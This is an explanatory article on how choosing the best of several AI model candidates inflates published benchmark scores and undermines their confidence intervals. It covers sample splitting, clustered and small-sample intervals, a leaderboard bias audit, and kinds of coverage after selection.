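# Sample splitting and confidence intervals for AI benchmark scores after model selection

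## Benchmark scores, error bars and the bias from choosing the best

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that AI developers use to measure what a model can do. An item is one of these questions or tasks, together with the rule for scoring an answer to it. A common rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The benchmark score is the mean of the item scores, so under this rule a model that gets 350 of 500 items right scores 70%.

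Developers usually score several candidates on the same benchmark, such as different checkpoints (snapshots of a model taken during training), prompts and training recipes, and publish the best score. Any choice that depends on observed scores is called selection. The winner is usually both good and lucky with the benchmark items, so its published score is too high on average. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it also invalidates the standard measures of uncertainty for the winner's score.

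The number of candidates can be large, and outsiders may never learn it. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before it released Llama 4. The tests took place under a policy that let a few companies keep the best result and withdraw the others. Picking the best of 27 inflates scores based on votes in the same way as scores based on marked answers.

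The usual remedy is sample splitting, in which the developer chooses a model using some benchmark items and measures its score on others. Whether this works depends on when the developer split the items and what they had already done with them.

### Three roles for data

Developers use training data to adjust a model's parameters. They choose among candidates using scores on the selection set, which machine-learning textbooks call the validation set. They keep the held-out set, which textbooks call the test set, out of both training and selection and use it only to estimate the chosen candidate's score.

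These labels describe how data are used, so a label can become false even if the data don't change. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives an example. A developer splits the data into training, validation and test sets, trains several versions of a simple classifier, picks the best one on the validation set and measures its error on the test set. Disappointed with the result, the developer repeats the steps with a neural network, gets a lower test error and adopts the network. That lower error is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the test set helped choose between the two methods. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, make the same distinction and would reserve the word "test" for data that play no part in development.

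### The ordinary interval

A score on 500 items is an estimate of something, and the error bar only makes sense once it is clear what. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a very large imagined population of similar questions. The target, meaning the unknown quantity that the interval should contain, is the score the model would get on that whole population. If a model answers a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is

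$$SE = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n},$$

and the ordinary 95% interval runs from $\hat p - 1.96\,SE$ to $\hat p + 1.96\,SE$. In Miller's made-up illustration a model scores 65.5% on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. The standard error is 0.7 points and the interval goes from about 64.2% to 66.8%. (Small benchmarks, and benchmarks whose items come in related groups, need other formulas.)

The 95% is the interval's coverage, which is the probability, over repeated sampling, that an interval contains its target. Any single interval either contains the target or doesn't, but if we repeatedly drew a fresh set of 5,000 problems, scored the same model on it and computed a new interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

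If a model is fixed in advance, each benchmark item is like a toss of the same biased coin, and the model's mean score is right on average. Seldin explains this by imagining that one item is replaced with a fresh one from the same population. A model fixed in advance stays the same after the swap, so the old and new items are interchangeable. If the items were also used to pick the model, the swap might change the winner, so the benchmark items are no longer like new ones. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) note in *Inference conditional on selection* that classical statistics avoids this problem by assuming that the analyst chose the quantity of interest before seeing the data.

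### Twenty equal candidates

Suppose a developer has twenty candidates, each with a true accuracy of exactly 70%. On a 500-item benchmark, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500} = 0.0205$, or 2.05 points. A candidate chosen before any scores are seen would score between 66.0% and 74.0% in about 95% of repetitions.

Suppose first that the twenty errors are independent. Each score is then 70 plus 2.05 times a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The largest of twenty such draws averages 1.87, so the best observed score averages about 73.8% (70 + 1.87 × 2.05), although no candidate is better than 70%.

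The ordinary interval extends 4.0 points below the winning score, so it misses the true accuracy of 70% whenever the winner scores above 74.0%. Each candidate stays below that line with probability 0.975, so all twenty do with probability $0.975^{20}$, or about 0.60. (The interval could also miss by lying too low, but only if all twenty candidates had unusually low scores.) The developer's 95% interval therefore contains the true accuracy in about 60% of repetitions. The real figure would be a few points lower, because the developer would compute the standard error from the inflated score, and at 73.8% the formula gives 1.97 points instead of 2.05.

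Independence is a harsh assumption. It would hold if each candidate had its own 500 items, whereas in practice all the candidates answer the same ones. When the draw happens to contain many hard items, every score drops together, and a drop that all candidates share has no influence on which of them wins. Only the part of the luck that differs between candidates feeds the winner's curse. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, one can write each error as a shared piece plus an individual piece, and the individual piece has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the full one. The shared piece averages out to zero over repetitions. The average inflation of the best of $N$ equal candidates is then

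$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\; \times SE \times m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal draws. With $\rho = 0.7$ the first factor is 0.55, and the inflation falls from 3.8 points to about 2.1. Coverage recovers to about 85%, which still means that the interval misses nearly three times as often as its label promises.

A correlation of 0.7 is a fair guess for closely related models, but only a guess. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) used item-by-item results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, to study twelve families of models whose members shared a developer and a base model. The average correlation between siblings' scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 across families, with a median of 0.71. In families that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the typical correlation was lower, at 0.42 to 0.58,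 except in one family trained by a method that barely changes the model, where it was 0.81. In the example above, the inflation would be 2.9 points at a correlation of 0.42 and 1.7 points at 0.81.

Pooling all the items can also give the wrong correlation. In one of these families, the sibling models' answers correlated at 0.89 when Yang and Chen pooled all the items, but the scores that decided the ranking correlated at only 0.46. The ranking gave two benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller one accounted for about 91% of the noise.

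### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The bias grows with the number of candidates, but each added candidate increases it by less. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of equal candidates, again with 70% accuracy and 500 items.

| Equal candidates | Average inflation, independent errors (points) | Average inflation, correlation 0.7 (points) | Coverage of the 95% interval, independent errors |
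|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 95% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 90% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 60% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 8% |

The row for two candidates looks reassuring only because the total error rate happens to stay at about 5%. A fixed candidate's interval lies too high 2.5% of the time and too low 2.5% of the time. With two candidates, the winner's interval lies too high about 5% of the time and almost never too low, so nearly every error overstates the model's score.

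All of this assumes that the candidates are equally good, which is the worst case. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between candidates can only reduce the bias. If one of the twenty had a true accuracy of 80% and the rest stayed at 70%, it would win almost every time. Choosing it after seeing the scores would be nearly the same as choosing it in advance, so the ordinary interval would be nearly right. Neufeld and colleagues tested ordinary 90% intervals in simulations. When the candidates did not differ at all, the winner's interval contained its true mean in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. The figure was 78% with moderate differences and 89% with strong ones.

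Between those extremes, the inflation depends on the reliability $\lambda$ of the scores, which *Decision System Engineering* (2026) defines as the share of their variance that comes from true differences in quality. For independent errors, the average inflation is $\sqrt{1-\lambda} \times SE \times m_N$. If half of the variance among twenty observed scores is real, the inflation is 2.7 points instead of 3.8. That is still more than one standard error, even though the scores carry a good deal of information about which candidate is better.

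Unequal noise worsens the bias from choosing the best. Suppose that one of ten equally good candidates has a score with no error. It wins only if the other nine all score below their true ability, which *Decision System Engineering* puts at about one contest in five hundred. A developer who saves money by scoring some candidates on a small subset of the items therefore makes those candidates more likely to win against equally good ones.

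When the candidates are equally good, using four times as many items halves the bias, because the bias is proportional to the standard error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The interval also becomes half as wide, so its coverage doesn't improve. For twenty independent candidates, it stays at 60%.

The true accuracy on a real benchmark is unknown, so researchers compare the winner's score with its score on items not used to choose it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small selection set. They then tested the final instructions on 600 other items. The winner's selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than its score on those items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Because the loops chose repeatedly using the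 same selection items, these gaps include luck from several rounds and are not a clean test of the one-round formula.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven openly available models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the winning prompt was scored on the same questions used to select it, its score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Some of that gap arises because the reference value describes a weighted mixture of the candidates rather than the single winner, so the winner's curse itself may be somewhat larger or smaller. Errors of this size sometimes made a tuned prompt look better than the default when it was worse.

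Picking the top scorer is still the best choice if the candidates' scores are equally noisy and nothing else is known about them. The problem is that choosing the best biases the score the developer publishes afterwards.

### Setting items aside before the choice, or after it

The developer with twenty candidates and 500 items wants an interval for the winner that actually has 95% coverage. The natural approach is to measure the winner on a separate set of items, which the developer could do at either of two times.

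The developer could split the benchmark before selection. They would set aside 250 of the 500 items at random, compare the twenty candidates on the other 250, and run only the winner on the items set aside. The developer could also split it after all twenty candidates have answered all 500 items and the winner is known. They would then draw 250 items at random, call them held-out, and compute the winner's score and interval from those alone.

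The two reports would look the same. Each would give one candidate's score on 250 randomly drawn items, with a standard error of about 2.9 points, and even the items could be the same. The reports differ in whether the scores on those items helped decide the winner. We therefore need to know whether an early split restores the promised 95% coverage, even if the model may have been trained on some of the locked items, and whether a late split restores any of the lost coverage.

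## What published intervals for AI scores count and leave out

Most published benchmark scores have no interval. Developers usually give one accuracy figure per model and call the model with the higher figure better, as Chandrahas observes in *evalci* (2026). *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which ranks systems by the share of 500 real software problems they fix. On 27 February 2026, two systems shared first place with 79.2%. The ordinary formula would give an interval from about 75.6% to 82.8% around that score, which includes the scores of all the top seven systems.

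Some reports do give intervals. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models has simple ones for a number of benchmarks. They come from the ordinary formula, so they account for chance in which items ended up in the benchmark, but they treat the items as unrelated and the model as fixed in advance. Miller finds some too wide, because Meta used the formula for right-or-wrong scoring even where items give partial credit, and others probably too narrow, because the items come in groups.

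Chatbot Arena, the voting site, also shows intervals around its ratings. These account for the limited number of votes a model has received, but not for how many unpublished variants a company tried before choosing that model.

An ordinary interval usually includes one more kind of luck. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so its score on an item is partly chance. Write $x_i$ for the model's average score on item $i$ over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of its score between attempts. Miller splits the variance of the benchmark score $\bar s$ into two parts:

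$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

The first part of the variance comes from drawing the items and the second from drawing the answers. Both add to the spread of the item scores, so a standard error computed from a single run already includes both. Developers can shrink the second part by having the model answer each item several times and averaging the scores. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, the second part makes up two thirds of the variance, and answering every item twice instead of once removes a third of the total. Miller advises against shrinking the second part by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. That changes the model being measured, and in one of his examples it triples the variance from the choice of items.

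### Related items and paired comparisons

DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM has the same math problems in many languages. If the analyst treats every question as independent, the confidence interval is too narrow.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. A cluster is a set of related items, such as all the questions about one passage. Let $SE$ be the ordinary standard error, and let $d_{i,c}$ be the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$ minus the benchmark score. Then

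$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i<j} d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}}.$$

The sum runs over pairs of different items in the same cluster. If the model tends to do well on both or badly on both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores on the items are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel, leaving roughly the ordinary standard error. If all the items in a cluster always get the same score, the cluster counts as one item.

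Miller computed both clustered and ordinary standard errors using Anthropic models. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM and 1.10 on RACE-H, which is a reading test like DROP. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's questions provide about as much information as a set of independent questions one ninth the size. A 95% interval built from the smaller standard error would contain the true score only about 48% of the time, even without model selection.

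Readers often care less about a model's score than about whether it beats another model. For this Miller recommends paired differences: subtract the two models' scores item by item, then compute the standard error of the differences. Items that are hard for both models then largely cancel out. If the item scores of models A and B have correlation $r$,

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

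In Miller's made-up MATH example, one model scores 65.5% and another 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 if they were uncorrelated.

Pairing does not correct for the winner's curse, because it cancels only the luck that all candidates share. Suppose a developer picks the best of twenty equally good candidates and compares it, on the same items, with an older model that is just as good. If the scores of all 21 models are equally correlated with one another, the winner leads by $1.87/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.3, paired standard errors on average. The 95% interval for the difference then lies entirely above zero in about 21% of repetitions, instead of the nominal 2.5%. These figures are the same at any correlation, because a higher correlation reduces the inflation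 of the winner's score and the width of the paired interval by the same factor.

### Benchmarks with few items

The ordinary confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the mean of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using this approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Such benchmarks, like the 75-item MLE-bench for machine-learning engineering, are increasingly common because hard, specialised items are expensive to write.

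The failure is easiest to see when a score is at or near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, then $\hat p = 1$, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 right, the interval extends above 100%. Both problems appear when Bowyer and colleagues apply the formula to results from a real 20-item test of tool use.

They also measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each, generated 200 sets of results for benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed items, also fell short of 95% coverage.

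One replacement they recommend is the Wilson interval. The ordinary formula computes the standard error at the observed score, which is why it collapses at 100%. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each possible true accuracy instead. It contains every accuracy $\theta$ for which

$$|\hat p - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}.$$

For 20 right answers out of 20, this gives an interval from 84% to 100%.

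The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, for which the analyst starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and then updates on the results. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the possible accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 99.9%. Bayesian intervals are defined differently from confidence intervals, but Bowyer and colleagues judged both by coverage, and both did well at small sizes. When small benchmarks had related items, Miller's clustered formula also gave poor coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage throughout.

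Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no exact number of items at which the ordinary interval becomes safe. Their alternatives are easy to compute and do no worse on large benchmarks, so there is little reason to keep the ordinary formula for right-or-wrong items. But a drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is small compared with the drop to 60% or 85% in the example of twenty equal candidates. Wilson and Bayesian intervals have the same weakness as the ordinary interval, because they also ignore how the model was selected.

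### Checkpoints, prompts and private variants

None of the formulas above accounts for the developer's earlier choice among checkpoints, prompts and scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and use tools), even if the developer compared them on the same items used to compute the published score.

Statisticians can correct for multiple comparisons, but an outsider can correct only for the comparisons that are visible. Chandrahas took the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 items, from a table in the Llama 3 report. Nine models make 36 pairs, and after a standard correction for 36 tests, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. The item-by-item answers were not public, so Chandrahas could not use paired differences, which would probably have separated more of the models. The correction guards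 against reading too much into the table, but if one of the nine scores was itself the best of thirty attempts, the right correction would be larger, and nobody outside the company could calculate it.

The concern is practical, since Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied to Singh and colleagues in 2025 that it invites all developers to submit more models, and that if one company submits more tests than another, the other is not necessarily treated unfairly. It also objected that the study's simulations treated the best variant's lead as luck when that variant might really be better.

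The reply about fairness doesn't solve the statistical problem, because a rule that lets everyone pick their best result inflates everyone's published result. The objection to the simulations is stronger, since real differences between variants do shrink the bias, but outsiders would need the scores of all the variants to tell how large those differences were. A simpler remedy would be to compute the published rating only from votes cast after the company chose a variant, since those votes could not have influenced the choice.

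Official guidance has begun to address uncertainty and repeated tuning, but separately. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a comment deadline of 31 March. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. No later version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In a separate document, AI 800-3, NIST applies more elaborate statistical models to 22 language models and finds that this approach often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

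*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) addresses the search for a good prompt. This guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. The network warns that trying to bring out a model's best performance can overfit, meaning that the improvements may suit the test items and not carry over to new ones. It also asks evaluators who refine a prompt or scoring rule over several rounds to log what they changed in each round, why, and how the results moved. A reader could at least count the candidates from such a log, but the published interval would still be wrong unless someone used the log to correct it.

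### An audit of public leaderboards

*SOTA or Luck?* (SOTA means "state of the art") is an attempt to measure the winner's curse on real leaderboards. Ideally, Xu and colleagues would draw many fresh benchmarks from the same population of items, rank the systems on each one, and see how much the winner's score was inflated. They had only one benchmark, so they treated it as the population and drew smaller benchmarks from it, a method called an m-out-of-N bootstrap.

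For SWE-bench Verified the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 items at random, with replacement, keeping every system's result on each item drawn. Systems that tend to fail on the same items therefore still do so in the resample.
2. Rank all the systems on these 268 items. Take the winner's score on them and subtract its score on the full 500. The difference is the winner's luck in this draw.
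3. Repeat 5,000 times and average.
4. Multiply by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or 0.73, because a benchmark with more items has a smaller bias.
5. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The resamples have to be smaller than the benchmark. Some of the gaps between the observed scores are due to luck, but the bootstrap treats them as real. With 500 draws from 500 items, the noise in each resample is only about as large as those accidental gaps, so the model that led by luck wins too often and the estimated bias comes out too small. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the noise outweighs the accidental gaps. If they are too small, the noise also outweighs real gaps, and the correction becomes too large. Xu and colleagues draw about $N^{0.9}$ items from a benchmark of $N$ items. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Correcting it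 with full-size resamples left 0.46 points of that bias, and using the smaller ones left 0.21.

They applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems, the correction was 0.90 points for each of the two leaders, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. (This averages the corrections for first and second place, because the leaders were tied. The correction for first place alone was 1.12.)

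The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison with 0.9 is rough because that figure describes the field of February 2026, and earlier fields were different. Miller's illustrative calculation for planning a benchmark also suggests that differences this small are hard to detect. In it, a paired comparison needs about 970 independent items to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. On the same assumptions, detecting a difference of 0.8 points would take more than 13,000 items.

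To check the corrections, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's items in half 200 times. Each time, they ranked the systems and computed the correction using one half alone, then checked the result against the winner's score on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the size of the winner's mean error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The 2.38 figure is larger than the bias on a full leaderboard because halving the number of items multiplies the bias by about 1.4. The table shows how much the results varied. A negative number means the correction went too far.

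| Benchmark | Items | Systems | Correction to the full leaderboard's top score (points) | Winner's mean error in the split-half check, before and after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 0.14, −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 1.96, 0.18 |
| Tau2-Bench Retail | 114 | 7 | 2.20 | 4.58, 1.53 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 4.35, −1.59 |
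| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 7.83, 3.22 |

The correction works well on the larger benchmarks but less reliably on those with 50 items, where it is most needed. Its proof assumes that systems fall into groups with exactly equal accuracy, separated by clear gaps. Xu and colleagues warn that the method can leave some bias or overcorrect when real differences between systems are about as large as the noise.

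The split-half check can detect only luck that differs between the halves. If a developer had tuned a system on all 500 items, its scores on both halves would be too high but would still agree. For the same reason, the bootstrap cannot detect selection that took place before a system reached the leaderboard. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases they leave aside, and it could matter more than the one they correct. If a developer had submitted the best of twenty equally good candidates whose scores had a 0.7 correlation, the submitted system's score on SWE-bench Verified would be about 1.9 points too high on average, twice the audit's correction.

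The same resamples show how uncertain the ranking is. Xu and colleagues record how often each system takes each place and report a range of places that covers at least 80% of its results. Both leaders of SWE-bench Verified range from first to sixth place. Thirteen systems have ranges with a place in common, so the audit puts them in one leading group. That group grows to 29 systems if the ranges cover 99% of the results, and shrinks to four if the resampling treats problems from the same software project as a cluster. Clustering barely changes the correction for first place, from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

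Neither the ranges nor the correction is a confidence interval for the winner's true score. The ranges describe places in a ranking, and Xu and colleagues state that these ranges do not provide simultaneous confidence coverage. The correction is a single number that removes an average bias but leaves the rest of the noise. In the simulation, it reduced the winner's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error size, only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. A reader could shift the ordinary interval down by 0.9 points, to about 74.7% to 81.9%, but nothing in the audit proves that this interval would contain the winner's true score 95% of the time.

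## What the interval is for and what makes it honest

The audit's shifted interval for the leaders of SWE-bench Verified, from about 74.7% to 81.9%, is meant to contain a leader's true score. But "true score" can mean several things, and an interval with 95% coverage for one of them can have much lower coverage for another. The developer therefore has to decide which one the interval should contain before checking its coverage.

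### Four possible targets

Suppose a developer compares two candidates on 500 items drawn at random from a large population of similar items. On the whole population, candidate A would get 72% right and candidate B 70%. The developer doesn't know this and keeps whichever scores higher on the 500. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the developer keeps A about 76% of the time and B about 24%.

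Let $\theta_k$ be candidate $k$'s accuracy on the population and $\theta_k^{\text{list}}$ its accuracy on these 500 items, averaged over many attempts at each item. The selected candidate is $\hat k$, with a hat because it depends on the data.

| Target | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The selected candidate's accuracy on this fixed list of items | $\theta_{\hat k}^{\text{list}}$ | Depends on the 500 items |
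| The selected candidate's accuracy on the population | $\theta_{\hat k}$ | 72% if A wins, 70% if B wins |
| The average accuracy of whatever the selection procedure returns | $\mathbb{E}[\theta_{\hat k}]$ | 71.5% |
| The accuracy of the truly best candidate | $\max_k \theta_k$ | 72% |

Someone about to use the selected model on new problems wants to know that model's accuracy on the population. The procedure's average, 0.76 × 72% + 0.24 × 70% = 71.5%, isn't the accuracy of either candidate, but it is useful to a team deciding whether to tune its next model the same way. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) uses a target of this kind to judge algorithms that divide people into groups by how they respond to a treatment. It averages an algorithm's error over all the samples that might have determined the groups, so the result describes the algorithm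 rather than one particular grouping.

The best candidate's accuracy is half a point higher than the selected candidate's on average, which is how much the developer loses by sometimes picking the wrong one. The winner's curse is also smaller when the target is the best candidate's accuracy, because the winning score averages 72.4%, which is 0.4 points above that target and 0.9 points above the selected candidate's average accuracy.

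Mistaking which quantity an interval is meant to cover can do more damage than ignoring selection. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald, 2015) considers the case where a statistician estimates the effect of one variable and lets the data decide whether to adjust for another. Dropping the adjustment changes what the estimate measures. In one scenario, an ordinary 95% interval that ignored the selection covered the effect as defined in the selected model at least 91% of the time, but its coverage of the effect in the full model fell as low as 56%. An interval designed to allow for selection did little better on the full-model effect, with a minimum of 62%, because it was designed for the effect in the selected model.

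The 91% figure, which looks mild next to the 60% for twenty equal candidates, comes from a scenario in which the statistician did not choose the model with the largest estimate. Leeb and colleagues leave out rules that search for the most extreme result because such rules are hard to justify statistically. A developer who keeps the highest benchmark score is following a similar rule.

At least one of the three also doubts that it is worth estimating a target that changes with the selected model. This is a serious objection in regression, where the same coefficient can mean different things in different models. It is weaker for AI benchmarks, because accuracy means the same thing for every candidate and the selected candidate is the one people will use.

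### A fixed list or a population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) separates the first two targets in the table. It calls accuracy on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all potential items like those in the benchmark "generalized accuracy". The mean item score estimates both, but with different uncertainty. If the list is fixed, luck in drawing the items adds no error, and Miller's variance formula reduces to the part for luck in the model's answers, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/n$.

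The ordinary standard error includes both parts, so its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the document, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, there is strong evidence that one model is better on these questions, but it is unclear which is better on similar ones.

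The gap between the two uncertainties depends on the benchmark. NIST compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One task is solving word problems about small tables of data, and the other is judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same problem, but their performance varied more between problems. For the same number of items and attempts, the table task therefore gives a more precise score for the fixed list and a less precise one for the population.

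The more elaborate statistical models in AI 800-3, called generalized linear mixed models, estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each AI model. Their added precision requires more assumptions, and it does not protect against the winner's curse if the score at the centre of the interval is too high.

The choice of target matters most when a model always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose the twenty equal candidates from the earlier example are like this, and the winner gets 369 of the 500 items right, or 73.8%. Running it again would give the same result, so the interval for its accuracy on the fixed list is a single point. That interval is correct however many candidates the developer tried, so this target has no winner's curse. But the same 73.8% is 3.8 points too high as an estimate of accuracy on the population.

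A published score can be read as a record of what happened or as a prediction about other problems. If a system fixed 396 of 500 software problems, model selection can't make that record false, but it does bias 79.2% as an estimate of the share of similar problems the system would fix.

If the answers are partly random, the fixed list has a winner's curse too. Suppose all twenty candidates have the same chance of success on any given item, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Randomness in the answers then gives each score a standard error of $\sqrt{(1/6)/500}$, or 1.8 points, and the best of twenty scores is about 3.4 points too high on average. If every candidate answers each item ten times and the developer averages the results, the inflation falls to 1.1 points, and it approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

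More attempts at the same items can't remove all the bias in estimating population accuracy if those items happen to suit one candidate better than another. That candidate will still tend to win, and it will still do worse on new items. From here on, the target is the selected candidate's accuracy on the population unless stated otherwise.

### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true score, and after selection we have to choose which repetitions to count. Let $C_k$ be the interval the developer would report for candidate $k$, and let $\alpha$ be the permitted error rate, such as 0.05 for a 95% interval.

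Unconditional coverage counts all repetitions, whichever candidate wins:

$$P(\theta_{\hat k} \in C_{\hat k}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Conditional coverage counts only the repetitions in which one particular candidate wins, and the requirement must hold for every candidate $k$ that could win:

$$P(\theta_{\hat k} \in C_{\hat k} \mid \hat k = k) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Simultaneous coverage requires the intervals for all the candidates to be right at once:

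$$P(\theta_k \in C_k \text{ for every } k) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage. To see this, split the repetitions according to which candidate won:

$$P(\theta_{\hat k} \in C_{\hat k}) = \sum_k P(\theta_{\hat k} \in C_{\hat k} \mid \hat k = k)\,P(\hat k = k) \ge (1-\alpha)\sum_k P(\hat k = k) = 1-\alpha.$$

The inequality holds because each conditional probability is at least $1-\alpha$, and the last step holds because some candidate always wins.

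An interval can have 95% coverage overall but lower coverage when a particular model wins. Suppose that A wins 900 of 1,000 repetitions and B wins 100, and that the reported interval contains the winner's accuracy in 880 of A's wins and 70 of B's. The interval is right 950 times in all, so its unconditional coverage is 95%, but its coverage when B wins is only 70%.

Simultaneous coverage also implies unconditional coverage, because if every interval contains its true value, so does the winner's. This holds for any way of choosing among the candidates, including choosing after seeing all the intervals. Simultaneous coverage does not imply conditional coverage, as a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues shows.

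They gave one candidate a true mean of 4 and all the others a true mean of 0, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. On the 500-item benchmark, this would be like one candidate leading the rest by about 8 points. They then drew 2,000 datasets, picked the highest score in each, and computed two kinds of 90% interval, one ordinary and one with the Bonferroni correction. The correction divides the permitted error rate among the candidates, which widens each interval so that they have simultaneous coverage.

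| Repetitions counted | Coverage of Bonferroni interval | Coverage of ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The truly best candidate won | 100% | 93.6% |
| Another candidate won | 81.1% | 0% |

The figures imply that the wrong candidate won about 9% of the time. Its true mean was 0, so it usually needed a score near 4 to win. An error that large puts the true mean far outside the ordinary interval and sometimes outside the wider Bonferroni interval. Overall, the Bonferroni interval covers the true mean more often than required only because the right candidate usually wins.

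### Is coverage on average enough?

Neufeld and colleagues argue that it isn't. Their example is a government that tries several social programs in a randomized trial and adopts the one with the best result. The Bonferroni interval fails mostly when the government has adopted an inferior program, so the government is wrong about both which program is best and how well the adopted one works. The same would be true of a company that releases the wrong checkpoint and overstates its accuracy. The company also can't tell from its own data that it is in the unlucky 9%.

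Leeb and Pötscher (2006) make a more general argument in *Can One Estimate the Conditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*. They suggest that once we know which model won, the relevant repetitions are arguably those in which the same model wins. Conditional coverage also helps with testing, because an interval that has it can be turned directly into a test of whether the selected candidate beats a fixed standard, whereas Neufeld and colleagues find it unclear how to get a p-value from a guarantee that averages over different winners.

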